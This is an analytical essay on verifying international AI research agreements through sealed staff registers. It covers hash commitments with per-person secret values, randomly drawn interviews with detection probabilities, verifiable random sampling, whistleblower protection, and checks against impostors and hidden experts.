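Governments already exchange staff totals by role under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. They report the number of scientists, engineers, technicians and support staff at each biological defence facility, and the scientific disciplines those staff cover, on the United Nations' *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures*. The forms have no space for a staff list, but they include a space for the facility's publications from the past year, with their authors, so a reader may still learn many of the scientists' names.

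Totals are also of little use if nobody checks them. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a study based on interviews with 53 experts, found low participation and doubts about whether the declarations were complete and accurate. Inspectors at an AI company could compare its total with the number of people who come through the doors, but even if the total were correct, they wouldn't know from it what those people are working on.

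A staff record could list each person by number, with their role, current project and start date. Inspectors would read it at the company and take no copy away. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on some kinds of AI research. In a similar one, companies keep records and show inspectors a selection on request. Scher, who also worked on the MIRI treaty proposal, thinks this gives weaker evidence than a full-time auditor in a company's offices, but that companies would probably accept it more readily.

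An inspector may still remember what he reads, and a description of someone's work can identify them, as Li found. A record that lists someone as "engineer, training systems" is therefore safer than one that describes what they invented.

To allow checks on a particular person, a neutral organisation could hold an encrypted list of names and open one entry at a time. The rules might require evidence of a violation and a judge's approval before an entry is opened. For searches of property, Scher suggests an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. Three organisations could also share the key, so that any two could open an entry together. One dishonest keyholder could then not steal the list or block a legitimate request, but two acting together could do both.

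Whoever holds a list of employees' names becomes a target for hackers and spies. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, verification staff who leaked information would face criminal penalties. Those penalties would probably deter a careless employee more than a spy who planned to leave the country. It would be safer if the company kept the only copy of the names and could still prove that it hadn't altered them.

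### Why hashing plain names protects nobody

A hash function turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and a good hash function makes it impractical to recover an unpredictable text from its string. A company might therefore give inspectors a list of hashed names and call it anonymous.

An adversary can identify employees from their hashed names without reversing the hashes. Suppose it obtains the hashed names of 500 employees and has 5,000 candidate names from papers and professional profiles. It can hash all 5,000 names and compare the results with the list to find which candidates are employees.

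This takes almost no time. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes software that processes 100,000 items in a fifth of a second on a laptop. At that speed, 5,000 names would take about a hundredth of a second. Adding each person's date of birth before hashing barely helps. Even an adversary who knew none of the dates would have only about 20,000 plausible ones to try for each name, and the laptop could try all 100 million combinations in less than four minutes.

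*No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), a post by the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, warns companies against treating hashed data as anonymous. JD Supra's *Hashing Doesn't Mean De-Identifying* mentions that the recipient of hashed email addresses from BetterHelp, an online counselling company, could undo the hashing.

### A secret value for each person

The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to each name before hashing it. Karamuk and colleagues use 32 random bytes, which allow about 10^77 possible values. The adversary would have to guess the name and the value together, so its list of candidates no longer helps. Each person needs a different value, because opening a single entry would reveal a shared value and expose the whole list.

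Cryptographers call the result a commitment. The company hands over the hashes now and can later open one entry by disclosing the name and its secret value. Inspectors then recompute the hash to check that it matches the one they received. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), in 1990 Richard Garwin proposed using commitments to declare NATO and Soviet forces in Europe.

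*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a version designed for North Korea's nuclear sites. The United States wanted a complete declaration at the start of talks, but North Korea had reason to fear that it would serve as a list of targets. Under this scheme, North Korea would hash each site's entry, then combine the hashes in pairs, repeating until one short hash was left. It would publish that hash and then disclose sites one at a time as the talks progressed. A company could do the same with its staff list.

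If the secret values leak, most of the protection is lost. An adversary with the 500 hashes and their secret values could test 5,000 candidates against every entry in 2.5 million attempts, which would take about five seconds on the same laptop. Employees who weren't among the candidates would stay hidden unless the adversary added them later.

Publishing only the final combined hash adds some protection, because the adversary has no separate entries to test. But whenever the company opens an entry, it must also disclose the hash of the entry paired with it, so this protection weakens as more entries are opened. The software by Karamuk and colleagues derives all of the company's values from one secret, which is convenient but means that a single theft exposes everyone. The company can't undo a leak by choosing new values, because others may have kept the old hashes.

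### Interviews by lot

A commitment can prove that a register hasn't changed, but not that it was accurate to begin with. Inspectors can test its accuracy by drawing staff numbers at random and interviewing the people who hold them.

Suppose that N people are on the register, k of them know of a violation, and inspectors interview n. The chance of reaching at least one person who knows is

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

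C(N, n) is the number of groups of n people that inspectors could draw from the register, and C(N − k, n) is the number of those groups that include nobody who knows. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that inspectors miss everyone who knows.

A register of 500 people is realistic for one large project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts 529 contributors to Meta's Llama 3 models. The table gives the chance that inspectors meet at least one person who would tell them about a violation, assuming that ten of the 500 know of it.

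| What happens | 30 interviews | 100 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| All ten would tell the truth | 46% | 90% |
| Only two of the ten would tell the truth | 12% | 36% |
| All ten would, but the company secretly draws five times and keeps the draw it likes best | 2% | 57% |
| The company leaves all ten off the register | 0% | 0% |

If eight of the ten people who know about a violation stay silent because they are loyal, frightened or well coached, even 100 interviews will probably fail to reveal it. If a threat silences all ten, no number of interviews will help. A violator would also try to tell as few people as possible, which becomes easier as AI agents do more of the work. If only one person knows, 100 interviews have a 20% chance of reaching that person.

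Inspectors can make coaching harder by drawing the numbers on the morning of the interviews. The company will still know whom they drew, because it has to release those people from work, but it will have only a few hours to prepare them. It could also coach the whole staff in advance, but it would have to either tell 490 people that there was something to hide or give them a script vague enough not to reveal it.

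Karamuk and colleagues' method prevents secret redrawing. They designed it for checking samples of private data, such as test questions for AI models, but it would also work for staff numbers. The company first lodges its hashes with several independent servers, under a label agreed in advance. A public network that issues an unpredictable random value every few seconds then determines the draw. An honest server will refuse a second set of hashes under the same label. The inspectors also ask the servers directly what the company lodged, so the company can't discard an unwelcome draw and blame a technical fault. This works as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and not enough of the network's operators collude to predict the value.

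A draw from the register can't select people who aren't on it. To find them, inspectors can stop people at random at the exits and check their staff numbers against the register. If 500 people are in the building, ten of them unregistered, and inspectors stop 100, they again have a 90% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. A missing entry is itself evidence, so this check doesn't require anyone to confess. The company's best way to evade it is to keep the ten at home or in another building.

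### Protecting the people interviewed

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that governments could set up interviews with AI staff in less than a year, and recommends holding them in neutral settings with guarantees of safety. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. The Iraqi interviews showed that such a right achieves little when staff are afraid to take part.

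An interview is most dangerous for an employee when it is unusual. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that companies regularly send many employees on short visits of equal length to a building that the inspectors control. A whistleblower's visit would then look like everyone else's. This is a further reason to prefer 100 interviews to 30. Sending everyone from a company with 100,000 employees would be impractical, so the visits would concentrate on the people most likely to know something.

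Each interviewee should be free to refuse to talk. Those who refuse should be able to sit in the room for the usual time, because if they left early, the employer could tell who had talked. Interviewees should also have some choice of place, since not everyone will trust the inspectors' building. The choice has to be limited to two or three standard places, because anyone who asked for a different one would stand out.

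Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. Such misconduct is a real danger, but this remedy would bring back the government minders used in Iraq. A lawyer chosen by the interviewee could watch the inspectors without reporting to a government.

Scher also lists lie detectors, while acknowledging that scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening. Scher argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. But the tests could seriously harm the people interviewed. Suppose ten of 500 employees were hiding something, and inspectors tested everyone with a device that caught eight of the ten and wrongly flagged one in ten of the others. The test would put 49 innocent people under suspicion.

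Inspectors' reports should leave out staff ID numbers as well as names, because the employer can look up whose they are. They should also omit any fact that only one or two people could have known, at least until the inspectors have confirmed it elsewhere.

If interview notes leak, the people interviewed need to know quickly. Existing confidentiality rules don't require an inspectorate to tell them, and an inspectorate that never recorded their names couldn't contact them directly. It could instead give each person a random code during the interview and publish the affected codes after a breach. Outsiders would learn only how many people the breach had affected.

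Some interviewees might have to leave the country. Scher and colleagues propose asylum for whistleblowers, but note that governments may need a further agreement to make reporting an AI violation grounds for it. Scher's later paper adds that the guarantee could cover the whistleblower's family. This help should depend on how much danger a person is in, not on how interesting their story is, because otherwise people would have a reason to invent stories, as some Iraqi defectors did.

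### Actors and missing experts

A state could exploit anonymity by sending impostors to the interviews. In February 2003 Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had done something similar, replacing the weapons experts at one facility with intelligence agents to deceive the inspectors. The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) reports that his own department's intelligence analysts had warned him a week earlier that such claims were "not credible".

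The inspectors in Iraq had a right to names, but they could not have verified the workforce from names alone, because an agent could have given the name of the expert he was replacing. Inspectors can use a name to detect an impostor only if they can compare it with something else, such as a photograph from a conference, and many engineers have no such public record.

Technical questions are a better test, because few impostors could spend an hour discussing a training run with a specialist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends checking whether staff have the knowledge their role requires, and whether the company has a normal number of people in that role. It also points out that an impostor could become a whistleblower.

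The company could also include a photograph in each register entry before the draw and open it in the interview room. This would prevent the company from choosing an actor after learning which numbers were drawn. It would have to register any actors in advance and keep them on staff, where colleagues might question their role. Inspectors shouldn't keep copies of the photographs, since a face can identify someone just as a name can.

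Stopping a state from hiding its experts is harder. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that a developer could evade inspections by finishing its work in an organisation that had never registered as an AI developer. None of the five designs would detect this directly, but neither would a full list of names from the registered companies. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding hidden projects.

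One advantage of a list of names is that inspectors can test it against names they already have, as UNMOVIC did. They can do the same with a sealed register by giving the company a name and asking it to open that person's entry. The request would reveal whom they suspected, so they should mix the name with several dozen others from published papers. If the company can't produce an entry, the person may work elsewhere, but the inspectors then have a reason to find out where. Philippe and colleagues would treat a suspect site in North Korea the same way, with inspectors having to visit it if the country had left it out of its declaration.
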